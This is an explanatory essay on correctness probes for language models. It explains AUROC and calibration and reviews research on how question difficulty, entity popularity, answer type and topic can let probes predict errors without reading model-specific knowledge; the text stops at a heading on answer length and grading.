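# Shortcut features in correctness probes: testing whether a probe reads what a language model knows

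## What a correctness probe is and why its success is ambiguous

A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activity whether the model's answer to a question is right. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and the model uses the last layer's hidden state to predict the next token. The probe takes a hidden state as input and returns a score between 0 and 1, which is high when the state resembles those that accompanied right answers in the probe's training data.

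Correctness probes are useful in practice because language models produce falsehoods as fluently as truths, and an error detector that takes little compute is worth having whatever it reads. They also matter scientifically, because if hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones, the model may hold information about its own errors that never reaches its output. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models could estimate the chance of their own answers being correct, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to identify false statements. Few people now dispute that such probes predict errors, but there is disagreement about what they read. A probe may score well because the hidden state reflects that the question is hard, that few people have written about the person it concerns, or that the answer is long, and anyone could find these things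 out without examining the model's hidden states.

### The training recipe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. A researcher runs a trained model over many inputs, collects its internal representations, and trains a second classifier to predict some property from them, without changing the original model. In a correctness probe, the property is whether the model's answer is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) built one in five steps in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*.

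1. They put questions to the model. The team used ten datasets, among them TriviaQA (general-knowledge trivia), Winobias (sentences in which the model must match a pronoun to one of two professions) and a set of math problems. Four models with seven or eight billion parameters answered in free text, one answer per question. Most datasets supplied 10,000 questions for training and another 10,000 for testing.
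2. They graded the answers. A grader is whatever rule, model or person decides which answers count as right. Here it was mostly a rule: an answer passed if it contained the reference answer ahead of any wrong alternative. On one dataset the rule rejected good answers, so a language model did the grading there. The team left out refusals.
3. They recorded a hidden state for each answer, which means choosing a layer and a token. The token can be the last one of the question, before the model has written anything, or the last one of the answer. It can also be what the team calls the exact answer token, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.
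4. They fitted a logistic regression to the hidden states and the grades.
5. They tested it on questions that had played no part in the fitting.

A logistic regression is about the simplest classifier there is. With h for the hidden state, it computes

p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Fitting means searching for the w and b that give high values to right answers and low values to wrong ones, with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorising. The team set aside a fifth of the training questions and used them to choose the layer.

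The regression is fitted to a label and a long list of numbers for each answer, with no information about why the answer is right. It can therefore use any direction in those numbers that correlates with the label. As one precaution, Orgad and colleagues dropped every question for which they could not locate an exact answer in the model's reply. Replies without one would tend to be labeled incorrect, and the probe could have learned to detect the missing answer.

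### Ranking and calibration

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from wartime radar engineering, but the quantity has a plain reading. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random: AUROC is the chance that the probe gives the right one the higher score, a tie counting as half. With s⁺ for the score of the right answer and s⁻ for the score of the wrong one, the formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which goes back to Hanley and McNeil in 1982, becomes

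AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Suppose a model answers five questions, three correctly and two incorrectly. The probe scores the correct answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the incorrect ones 0.6 and 0.4. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives six pairs. The probe ranks four pairs correctly, ties on one and gets one backwards (0.4 against 0.6). Counting the tie as half, AUROC is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Plain accuracy is easier to inflate. If a model gets 80 percent of questions right, a probe that labels every answer correct has 80 percent accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

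AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration concerns their values. A probe is calibrated if, among the answers it scores at 0.3, about 30 percent are right. Medical statistics has the same requirement, and *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* illustrates it with patients: of those with a predicted risk of 30 percent, 30 percent should go on to have the event. One common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of right answers in it. Another, the Brier score, is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. For the five answers above, three ways of scoring come out like this:

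| Scoring | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Every score halved | 0.45, 0.35, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Halving the scores keeps their order, so AUROC stays the same while the Brier score gets worse. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves the general rule that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. The constant score of 0.6 has zero expected calibration error because it equals the model's overall accuracy, a loophole that *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, but it cannot distinguish between answers. So a probe may be well calibrated and useless for ranking, or the reverse, as *What LLM Forecasters Know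 but Don't Say* (2026) also notes. Some work does check calibration. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) compares a probe's predicted success rate with the model's actual rate and finds a reasonable match.

Neither measure shows what kind of information a score is based on. Suppose half of a model's questions are easy and half are hard, and it gets 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones right. A predictor that uses only the difficulty of the question, giving 0.9 for easy and 0.3 for hard, is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.81. Three quarters of the right answers come from easy questions and seven eighths of the wrong ones come from hard questions, so a random pair of one right and one wrong answer usually consists of a right answer to an easy question and a wrong answer to a hard one, which the predictor ranks correctly. When both questions are equally difficult, it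 does no better than chance. This matters for the recipe above because, with one answer per question, every pair that AUROC compares comes from two different questions.

### The claim that models know more than they show

Orgad and colleagues conclude that language models encode more information about the truthfulness of their own output than earlier work had recognised. Their stronger claim is that models "may encode the correct answer, yet consistently generate an incorrect one".

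The detection scores are high. At the exact answer token, the probe on Mistral-7b-instruct reached an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on both Winobias and the math problems. The probe on Llama3-8b-instruct reached 0.83, 0.93 and 0.95. The team compared these scores with those of detectors that need no probe, such as the lowest probability the model gave to any token of its answer, or the model's output when asked whether that answer was true. On all three datasets, the probe beat the best of these detectors for both models, by between 0.04 (Llama on TriviaQA) and 0.33 (Mistral on Winobias).

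But the same probes already scored between 0.72 and 0.82 at the last token of the question, before the model had written a word. The team takes this as a sign that the hidden state reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. That may be true, but a rough estimate of difficulty would produce the same scores, as the arithmetic with easy and hard questions shows. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the score rises from 0.76 at the end of the question to 0.85 at the exact answer, so something about the answer does help the probe. It is unclear what, because by then the hidden state also carries the answer's wording.

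Orgad and colleagues also tested each probe on datasets other than its own. Most scores stayed above 0.5, but the probes did little better than a detector based on the model's output probabilities, except between tasks that call for similar skills, such as two kinds of fact recall. They infer that models have several skill-specific encodings of truth rather than a universal one. But a probe that had learned the quirks of its own dataset would transfer just as poorly, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

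Their evidence for the stronger claim comes from another experiment, in which the team drew 30 answers to each question from the model and let the probe pick the one with the highest score. Accuracy rose on all three tasks. On TriviaQA the gain reached 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including those the model mostly got wrong and those where it wavered between a right and a wrong answer. This is the paper's best evidence for something like internal knowledge of error, because the candidates all answer the same question and difficulty therefore cannot explain the choice. However, in the mostly-wrong group the same wrong answer came up at least half the time, so a majority vote fails there almost by definition and any informative method has a lot of room to improve on it. The candidates also differ in length, phrasing and how familiar the names in them are, and the team did not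 test whether a method that used only the text would have done as well. They compared the probe with greedy decoding (always taking the likeliest next token), a random pick and a majority vote.

### Shortcut learning and the language-inference precedent

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under different conditions. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them fails when a cow stands on a beach. Their closest parallel to a correctness probe is a network that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's usual rate.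 A correctness probe could similarly learn difficulty by recognising the kind of question and predicting errors from the language model's usual error rate on that kind.

For correctness probes, the term "shortcut feature" needs a slightly different sense. Here it means a property of the question, the answer or the dataset that predicts correctness and can be determined without access to the model's internal state. Such a feature may still predict correctness on new data, since hard questions tend to stay hard. But a good score from a probe that relies on it doesn't show that the model knows whether its answer is correct.

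*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a shortcut in correctness probing. Some benchmarks mix easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model gets the older ones right and the later ones wrong, so a probe can appear to classify correctness by detecting only whether a question mentions a recent year. The remedy was to add obscure questions about older facts, which the model also gets wrong, and to test the probe on older facts alone.

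The clearest precedent is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For a large dataset called SNLI, crowd workers read an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. The task should require reading both sentences. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 67.0 percent of the test set correctly, against 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. This was possible because the workers wrote differently for each label. They used words like "nobody" and "no" in contradictions, replaced specific words with general ones in hypotheses that followed from the premise ("animal" for "dog"), and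 added purposes to neutral hypotheses, which also tended to be longer. The researchers then split the test set into examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. One strong system that read both sentences scored 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets. Their classifier, which saw only the hypothesis, clearly beat the most-common-label baseline on six of them, and on one of those it beat the best published result for systems that saw both premise and hypothesis. On the other four it did no better than the most common label. They argued that anyone reporting results on such a dataset should also report a hypothesis-only baseline. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language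 Inference* (2024) finds similar give-aways in hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers.

Readers can easily conclude too much from a baseline like this, whether it succeeds or fails. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took 600 examples that a model could label from part of the input and rewrote the remaining part so that the correct label changed. A model trained on the full input mostly used the context even though it could have ignored it, following the change 75 to 90 percent of the time for every kind of edit except neutral to entailment (42 percent). Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a baseline can fail even when the dataset contains a shortcut. They built a version of SNLI in which a code word in the premise and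 another in the hypothesis together determined the label, but neither was informative alone. Any classifier that sees both sentences can exploit that pattern, but one that sees only one of them can't detect it. In the real SNLI, adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1 to 74.6 percent and solved 15 percent of the examples that had counted as hard.

A correctness probe could be using a shortcut if a text-only baseline, which sees the question and answer but nothing from inside the model, also performs well, though this does not prove that it is. A weak baseline rules out only the shortcuts that the baseline was able to learn. Unlike a hypothesis without its premise in language inference, a question and its answer contain all that a well-informed reader needs to judge whether the answer is right. A text-only predictor that does well may therefore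 be using factual knowledge, but its performance still weakens the case that the probe's success reflects knowledge inside the tested model.

### Five claims behind one score

"The model knows when it is wrong" can mean at least five things, listed here from the least ambitious to the most.

1. The probe predicts errors: on new questions its AUROC is above 0.5.
2. The probe adds to what a text-only baseline gets.
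3. The probe finds a model-specific signal, meaning information about correctness in the model's own hidden states that neither the text-only baseline nor a probe on another model's hidden states recovers.
4. The probe responds to this answer being wrong, and not only to the question being hard.
5. The model itself uses the signal when it produces its answers.

These claims do not form a strict logical order, so each requires its own comparison. For example, a fact-checker that reads only the text responds to a particular answer being wrong without using any model-specific signal.

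It is well established that probes predict errors, and this also holds for newer models. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues, who could read correctness from the hidden states of every instruction-tuned model they tried and of one distilled reasoning model (a model trained to imitate a stronger one that writes out its reasoning).

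It is less clear whether a probe adds information beyond the text, partly because few researchers have checked. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* subtracts the score of the strongest question-feature baseline from the probe's best score, and notes that most of the probing literature omits this comparison. The checks that do exist give different results. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that ten features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes when models answered in free text. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), by contrast, a regression on 202 surface features of the question and answer barely beat chance (AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.59) at predicting whether a model would change its first answer and whether its second would be right. Those features were word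 statistics and lengths, so by the reasoning of Feng and colleagues, the result rules out shallow cues but not subtler ones.

A signal can go beyond the text baseline and still not be specific to the model, because models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness about as well as another model's did in most comparisons on full test sets. When they looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own hidden states had an advantage of around 5 percent on factual questions and none on mathematics.

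Researchers can check whether a probe detects wrong answers rather than hard questions by adding question features to the baseline or by comparing two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does both for models that pass text through the same layers several times. Adding hidden states to a baseline that already included question features raised AUROC by about 0.05, and the hidden states still carried some signal about which of two answers to the same question was right. But in one set of 237 such pairs, the right answer stated its conclusion later than the wrong one 78 percent of the time, so part of that signal may come from the timing of the conclusion.

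An AUROC cannot establish the separate claim that the model uses the signal. Belinkov explains that the probe and the model are trained separately, so a good score shows that information is present in the hidden state but not whether the model uses it. Belinkov cites experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which probes recovered a property that was of no use for the task the model had learned. Evidence of use has to come from intervening on the hidden state and checking whether the output changes. Even a positive result would not establish that the signal is specific to the model. A model that hedged whenever a rare name came up would be using information about its likely errors, but anyone reading the question could have the same information.

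## Checking the question: difficulty, popularity, answer type and topic

An outsider can often guess whether a language model will answer a question correctly before the model responds. It helps to know how widely people write about the person or thing in the question, how hard the question is, what type of answer it calls for and what its topic is. The model's hidden state contains information about all four, which a correctness probe can detect.

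### Why rare names predict wrong answers

Language models learn facts largely through repetition. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this by searching the models' training text. They took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (a set of real search queries), identified the main entity in each question and in its answer, and counted the training documents that mention both. For a question about the city where Dante was born, those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000. The count is a rough measure. When the team read one document for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents held enough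 information to answer the question and another 27 percent held something relevant.

Models might do worse on rare facts because those facts are harder. The team found that people did best on the Natural Questions items with the fewest documents, the opposite of the pattern in models. But those people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their scores are weak evidence of how hard the facts are to remember. Retraining gives better evidence. The team sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every matching document from a training corpus (about 30 percent of the corpus) and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Compared with a model trained on the full corpus, it did much worse on questions that originally had many documents and only slightly worse on those that had few.

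Most developers keep their training data private, so researchers usually need a stand-in for these counts. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the monthly page views of an entity's Wikipedia article. They built a dataset called PopQA by sampling about 14,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The facts cover 16 relations, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, and the researchers used a fixed template for each relation to turn its facts into questions ("Who was the director of ...?"). They tested ten models, from 1.3 billion parameters up to GPT-3.

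GPT-3 got 35 percent of the questions right. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and correctness was roughly 0.4 for its davinci-003 version and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model. On the 4,000 least popular questions, davinci-003 got 19 percent right, not much more than the 15 percent of a GPT-Neo model with six billion parameters. Mallen and colleagues concluded that the question alone can be enough to predict whether a model has memorised a fact. They used this to build a system that let the model answer from memory when page views were above a threshold and looked up a document when they were below it. They fitted one threshold per relation to graded answers, much as one fits a probe. With davinci-003, the system reached 46.5 percent accuracy, 5.3 points more than any system that treated all questions alike. The threshold acts as a crude correctness predictor without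 access to hidden states.

Larger models have since made progress on obscure facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests rare facts that have more than one verified answer. Open models with fewer than ten billion parameters recalled the complete set of answers 5 percent of the time on average, while the best one with more than a trillion did so 52 percent of the time. But popularity still predicts errors. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between storing a fact and being able to recall it. A model has stored a fact if it can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. It knows the fact if it also answers each of four separate questions about it correctly more often than not. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least viewed fifth.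 Without reasoning first, it could recall 85 percent of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63 percent of the rare ones. Reasoning narrowed that gap from 21 points to 12.5.

This result supports one of Orgad and colleagues' claims, that models store answers they fail to give. But it also means that a probe could predict many of these failures from how rare the name is, without detecting that the model had stored the answer.

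Whether a model is more often right about popular entities depends on the model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 entities into three popularity bands by the number of statements Wikidata holds about them. DeepSeek V3.2's precision (the share of its statements that were right) rose from 0.37 in the least popular band to 0.48 in the most popular. GPT-5.4's precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62, although it recalled more of the facts about popular entities. Llama 4 Scout's precision hardly changed. Precision is the relevant measure here because a correctness probe judges only the answers a model gives. A probe that learned from DeepSeek's answers to use popularity as a sign of correctness would be misled on GPT-5.4's, where greater popularity goes with lower precision.

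### How a hidden state carries familiarity

Popularity can be a shortcut for a probe only if the hidden state reflects it, and there is direct evidence that it does. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then decomposed the hidden state at the last token of the name with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large set. For all four kinds of entity, some directions were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. The directions that separated the two most cleanly were in the middle layers. One direction for unknown entities was active on the misspelled name "Michael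 Joordan" and on the invented film "20 Angry Men".

These directions also affect the model's behavior. Amplifying the unknown-entity direction in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. So at least one real model hedges when a name is unfamiliar. But the direction concerns the entity, and it is active before the model's answer is determined.

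*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) traces familiarity to the training data. A model begins to represent a relation linearly once the relation's subject and object pairs have appeared together often enough, whenever in training that happens. A regression on measurements of these representations can estimate how often a term such as "The Beatles" occurs in the training data.

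Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, directly compared a probe with popularity. They gave each model only the words "This document describes", followed by the name of one of 3,472 PopQA entities. They took the hidden states at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model, and averaged them. Their probe, KEEN, is a logistic function of that average and predicts the share of questions about the entity, about five per entity, that the model will answer correctly. On entities not used in training, the correlation between KEEN's predictions and the true share ranged from 0.58 to 0.68 across six models. For Wikipedia page views, the correlation was 0.25 to 0.32.

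Some of that large gap may come from how the team measured popularity. Page views span several orders of magnitude, so a few very famous names dominate a correlation computed on raw counts. In a footnote, Gottesman and Geva report a version that uses the logarithm of page views with a cut-off. KEEN still led in every case, but only narrowly when the task was to predict the accuracy of biographies written by the model Vicuna 13B. There, the correlation for popularity rose from 0.37 to 0.65, against 0.66 for KEEN.

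Topic may explain more of the gap. In a variant of the probe that works on vocabulary tokens, the tokens that raised the predicted score included "Senator", "Players" and "Movie". Pythia 12B answered 54 to 67 percent of questions correctly for four entities with a strong "Senator" component, compared with 35 percent for the average entity. Anyone who recognises that a name belongs to a politician or a film has the same information, and none of the baselines in the comparison included entity type.

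One of their experiments does suggest that KEEN scores reflect something about the model itself. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about a single entity and repeated this for 20 entities. Accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 0.16 on average and its KEEN score by 0.18, although the entity's fame had not changed. Scores for other entities stayed roughly constant, even though the model had become worse at answering questions about them. In a group of 85 of these entities, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the KEEN score went from 0.46 to 0.49. Gottesman and Geva could recover most of the lost answers by transplanting hidden states past the later layers, which suggests that KEEN tracks what the model has stored about an entity rather than what it will output. KEEN also cannot distinguish between questions about the same entity. It may estimate that the model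 will be 55 percent accurate about Napoleon, but it cannot identify the question about his military academy as one the model gets wrong.

### What a familiarity detector misses

If a correctness probe mostly detects familiarity, it should catch errors about obscure people and miss errors about famous ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with 12,293 Wikidata facts in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They divided wrong answers into two groups by preventing the model from attending to the subject's name and measuring how far its output shifted. They called an error associated if the shift was larger than the average for right answers, because the model had drawn on what it had learned about the subject. An example is the answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that many texts connect with him. They called the other errors unassociated.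 These resemble blind guesses, such as a made-up birthplace for somebody the model has learned nothing about.

For LLaMA-3-8B, the results by page views look like this:

| Subject's popularity | Right answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Standard detectors separated unassociated errors from right answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.69, and the low end of that range is no better than chance. In the middle layers, the hidden states at the subject's name were about 5 percent smaller in overall size for unassociated errors than for right answers, but about the same size for associated errors and right answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether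 the result is true.

The paper's sorting of errors somewhat favours this conclusion, because it classes errors as associated when they depend on the subject as heavily as right answers do. The paper acknowledges this for its attention measurements. Even in the highest popularity band, unassociated errors outnumber associated ones by more than two to one, so a familiarity detector would still catch most mistakes there. But a single AUROC on a dataset full of obscure names would hide how poorly a detector does on the rest.

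### Measuring popularity

Page views measure fame well, but they are a poor guide to training exposure for entities that rarely appear in the training data. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) studied OLMo, a family of models whose training data is all public. They counted mentions of 2,000 entities in 7.4 trillion tokens of that data and compared the counts with page views. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.76. However, the sample contained only the rarest and the most common entities of five kinds, which makes the correlation look stronger. It was 0.41 among the common entities and 0.10 among the rare ones. They also asked the larger OLMo model to judge which of two rare entities was more popular. The resulting ranking had a correlation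 of 0.31 with the training counts, compared with 0.10 for page views.

A probe can therefore beat page views among obscure entities just by measuring popularity better, because the hidden state holds a better record of how often a name came up in training. Counts from a large text corpus are a better control than page views, and they need not come from the model's own data. Kandpal and colleagues found that five corpora ranked TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Another option is to measure the probability a model assigns to the name itself. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) did this for 22 models and found an average rank correlation of 0.70 with page views. But if that probability comes from the tested model, it is no longer information that an outsider could have.

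Accuracy also depends on more than the subject's fame. Kandpal and colleagues found that counts of the question or answer entity alone no longer correlated with accuracy when the two appeared together in fewer than five documents. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) finds that how often the two entities occur together is the best popularity measure for predicting accuracy. When the models it tested were wrong, 40 to 70 percent of the entities they named were more popular than the correct one. So a famous name in the answer can be a sign of error, even though models are usually more accurate on questions about famous subjects.

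### Difficulty

Popularity matters little for a math problem, which a model may fail because the solution needs many steps or an unusual idea. The standard measure of difficulty is based on people's results. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates each problem's difficulty and each test taker's ability together, so a problem doesn't look easy merely because strong test takers attempted it.

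Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict a problem's difficulty rating before the model began its answer. They used 500 problems from each dataset and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty on held-out problems. The best probe for each dataset reached 0.88 on AMC, a set of American math competition problems, and 0.81 on programming problems from Codeforces contests, both with ratings based on human results. On GSM8K, a set of elementary-school word problems rated by the success rates of other language models, the best probe reached only 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell infer that models represent difficulty for people much better than difficulty for other models.

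This comparison is confounded because the datasets differ in both their problems and the source of their ratings. GSM8K problems are all easy, so the differences between them may be harder to detect whatever the source of the ratings. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) comes closer to a fair test by predicting both human difficulty and the model's own success rate from the same hidden states. The gap remains, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

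Human difficulty is thus easier to find in the hidden state than the correctness a probe is meant to predict. A probe trained on graded answers will tend to use human difficulty wherever it correlates with the model's errors. The strength of that correlation depends on the model and on how long it reasons. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* finds that as a model reasons more, the difficulty a probe predicts for that model correlates less with human ratings. Human difficulty then becomes a weaker shortcut, but the probes also predict less well, and non-linear probes do not recover the loss.

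It is less clear how the hidden state comes to encode difficulty. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a linear probe on DeepMath, a set of olympiad-style problems labelled by difficulty. The probe sorted new DeepMath problems by level and correctly rated GSM8K problems as easier. But GSM8K consists of word problems for schoolchildren, which use very different language from olympiad problems, so the probe could have told them apart by vocabulary. The encoded difficulty does seem to affect what the model does, however. Lugoloobi and Russell pushed the hidden states of a small math model towards the easy end of their probe's scale, and the model's accuracy improved, apparently because it stopped getting stuck in repetition that used up its available space.

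Researchers who lack human difficulty ratings can use other models' success rates, but these may go out of date. As Lugoloobi and Russell trained the same small model further with reinforcement learning, the probe for human difficulty improved along with the model's accuracy, while the probe for model-based difficulty got worse. Researchers should not use the tested model's own success rate, because it is the outcome that the shortcut is supposed to predict.

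In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) suspect that difficulty is a minor problem in practice, because the questions within one dataset tend to be similarly complex. That may be true of short factual questions, but not of competition problems or a test set that combines several benchmarks.

### Relations and answer types that invite guessing

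A model can answer a question correctly without knowing anything about its subject, and PopQA's results by relation show where this happens. For directors, authors and occupations, accuracy was fairly low and, in the larger models, rose with the subject's popularity, as expected if the model has to have learned the fact. For countries and sports, accuracy was often higher and depended less on popularity. For countries, Mallen and colleagues found no trend in accuracy with page views in any of the three models they plotted.

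They attribute this to guessing. Some relations have few possible answers, and a model can do well by giving the most common one, such as red for a question about colour. In other cases, the name in the question suggests an answer, sometimes a wrong one. When asked what country Pierre is in, davinci-003 answered France, but the question was about the capital of South Dakota. In a similar dataset called EntityQuestions, many questions about capitals concern obscure districts with names like "canton of Marseille-Belsunce", where the expected answer is Marseille. Accuracy on these questions is high at both ends of the popularity scale and lower in the middle. A control that assumes a straight-line relation between popularity and correctness would miss this pattern.

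The hidden state is bound to encode the relation, because the model needs it to answer the question. In PopQA, a researcher can read the relation from the question template. A probe that scored every question about a country high and every question about a director low would do better than chance without using anything specific to the individual question. Guessing also adds noise to the probe's training labels, because a lucky guess counts as correct just as a remembered fact does.

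The type of answer a question calls for can also be a shortcut, because some types are easier to get right. Random guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right and almost no open ones, so *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark for factual accuracy, leaves out yes/no questions. On Mintaka, a dataset of general-knowledge questions, Seo and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B was right on 73 percent of yes/no questions, 55 percent of those that ask for an entity and 40 percent of those that ask for a number. The effect on probes seems modest on this dataset, since the AUROC of their probe fell only from 0.77 to 0.76 when they removed the yes/no and numerical questions.

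### How topic inflates a pooled AUROC

Models are better at some topics than at others, and topic is among the easiest things to read from a hidden state or from the question itself. The earlier arithmetic for easy and hard questions also applies to topics, and counting the pairs shows where the probe's score comes from. Suppose a model answers 500 questions on topic A, getting 450 right and 50 wrong, and 500 on topic B, getting 150 right and 350 wrong. Suppose also that a probe reads only the topic and gives every answer the model's accuracy on that topic, which is 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B.

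With 600 right and 400 wrong answers in total, there are 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs to rank.

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Probe's ranking | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 450 × 350 = 157,500 | correct | 157,500 |
| A | A | 450 × 50 = 22,500 | tie | 11,250 |
| B | B | 150 × 350 = 52,500 | tie | 26,250 |
| B | A | 150 × 50 = 7,500 | backwards | 0 |

The credit adds up to 195,000, so the pooled AUROC is 195,000 / 240,000 = 0.8125. Within topic A, all 22,500 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 11,250 / 22,500 = 0.5. Within topic B, it is 26,250 / 52,500, which is also 0.5. The probe scores well on the pooled data but does no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones within either topic.

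For two topics of equal size with accuracies p and q, where p is the higher, the general result is

AUROC = ½ + (p − q) / (2(p + q)(2 − p − q))

With accuracies of 90 and 30 percent, this gives ½ + 0.6 / 1.92 = 0.8125 again. With 70 and 50 percent it gives 0.60, so a moderate difference in accuracy between topics has a much smaller effect.

Pooling can also hide real ability. Suppose a better probe still ranks every answer on A above every answer on B, but reaches an AUROC of 0.7 within each topic. The 75,000 pairs within topics now contribute 52,500 credits instead of 37,500, and the pooled AUROC becomes 210,000 / 240,000 = 0.875. The probe has gone from useless to moderately good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones within a topic, but the pooled AUROC has risen by only 0.06.

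Seo and colleagues found a real case with similar numbers. ParaRel is a set of short factual prompts in 31 domains, and LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy in many of them is close to 0 or 1, partly because the answer key is incomplete. A predictor given only the question, encoded by a small separate text model, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on domains that also appeared in its training data. A probe on LLaMA's hidden states reached 0.89. On domains new to both, the question-only predictor fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70.

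The drop is expected because the probe has no grades to learn from when the topic is new. In the example with topics A and B, the hidden state supplies only the topic. The probe learns from the grades in its training data that the model does badly on topic B, and stores this in its own weights. High scores on familiar topics can therefore come from the model's record on those topics, which anyone with the graded answers could compile, without any signal of error inside the model.

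On the new domains, the probe's lead over the question-only predictor rose from 0.06 to 0.13, so its advantage there cannot come from memorised error rates for each domain. It could still come from popularity, because famous and obscure names occur in every domain and LLaMA's hidden states reflect the difference, while a text model with 22.7 million parameters encodes little information about who is famous.

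## Checking the answer and its label: length, wording and grading

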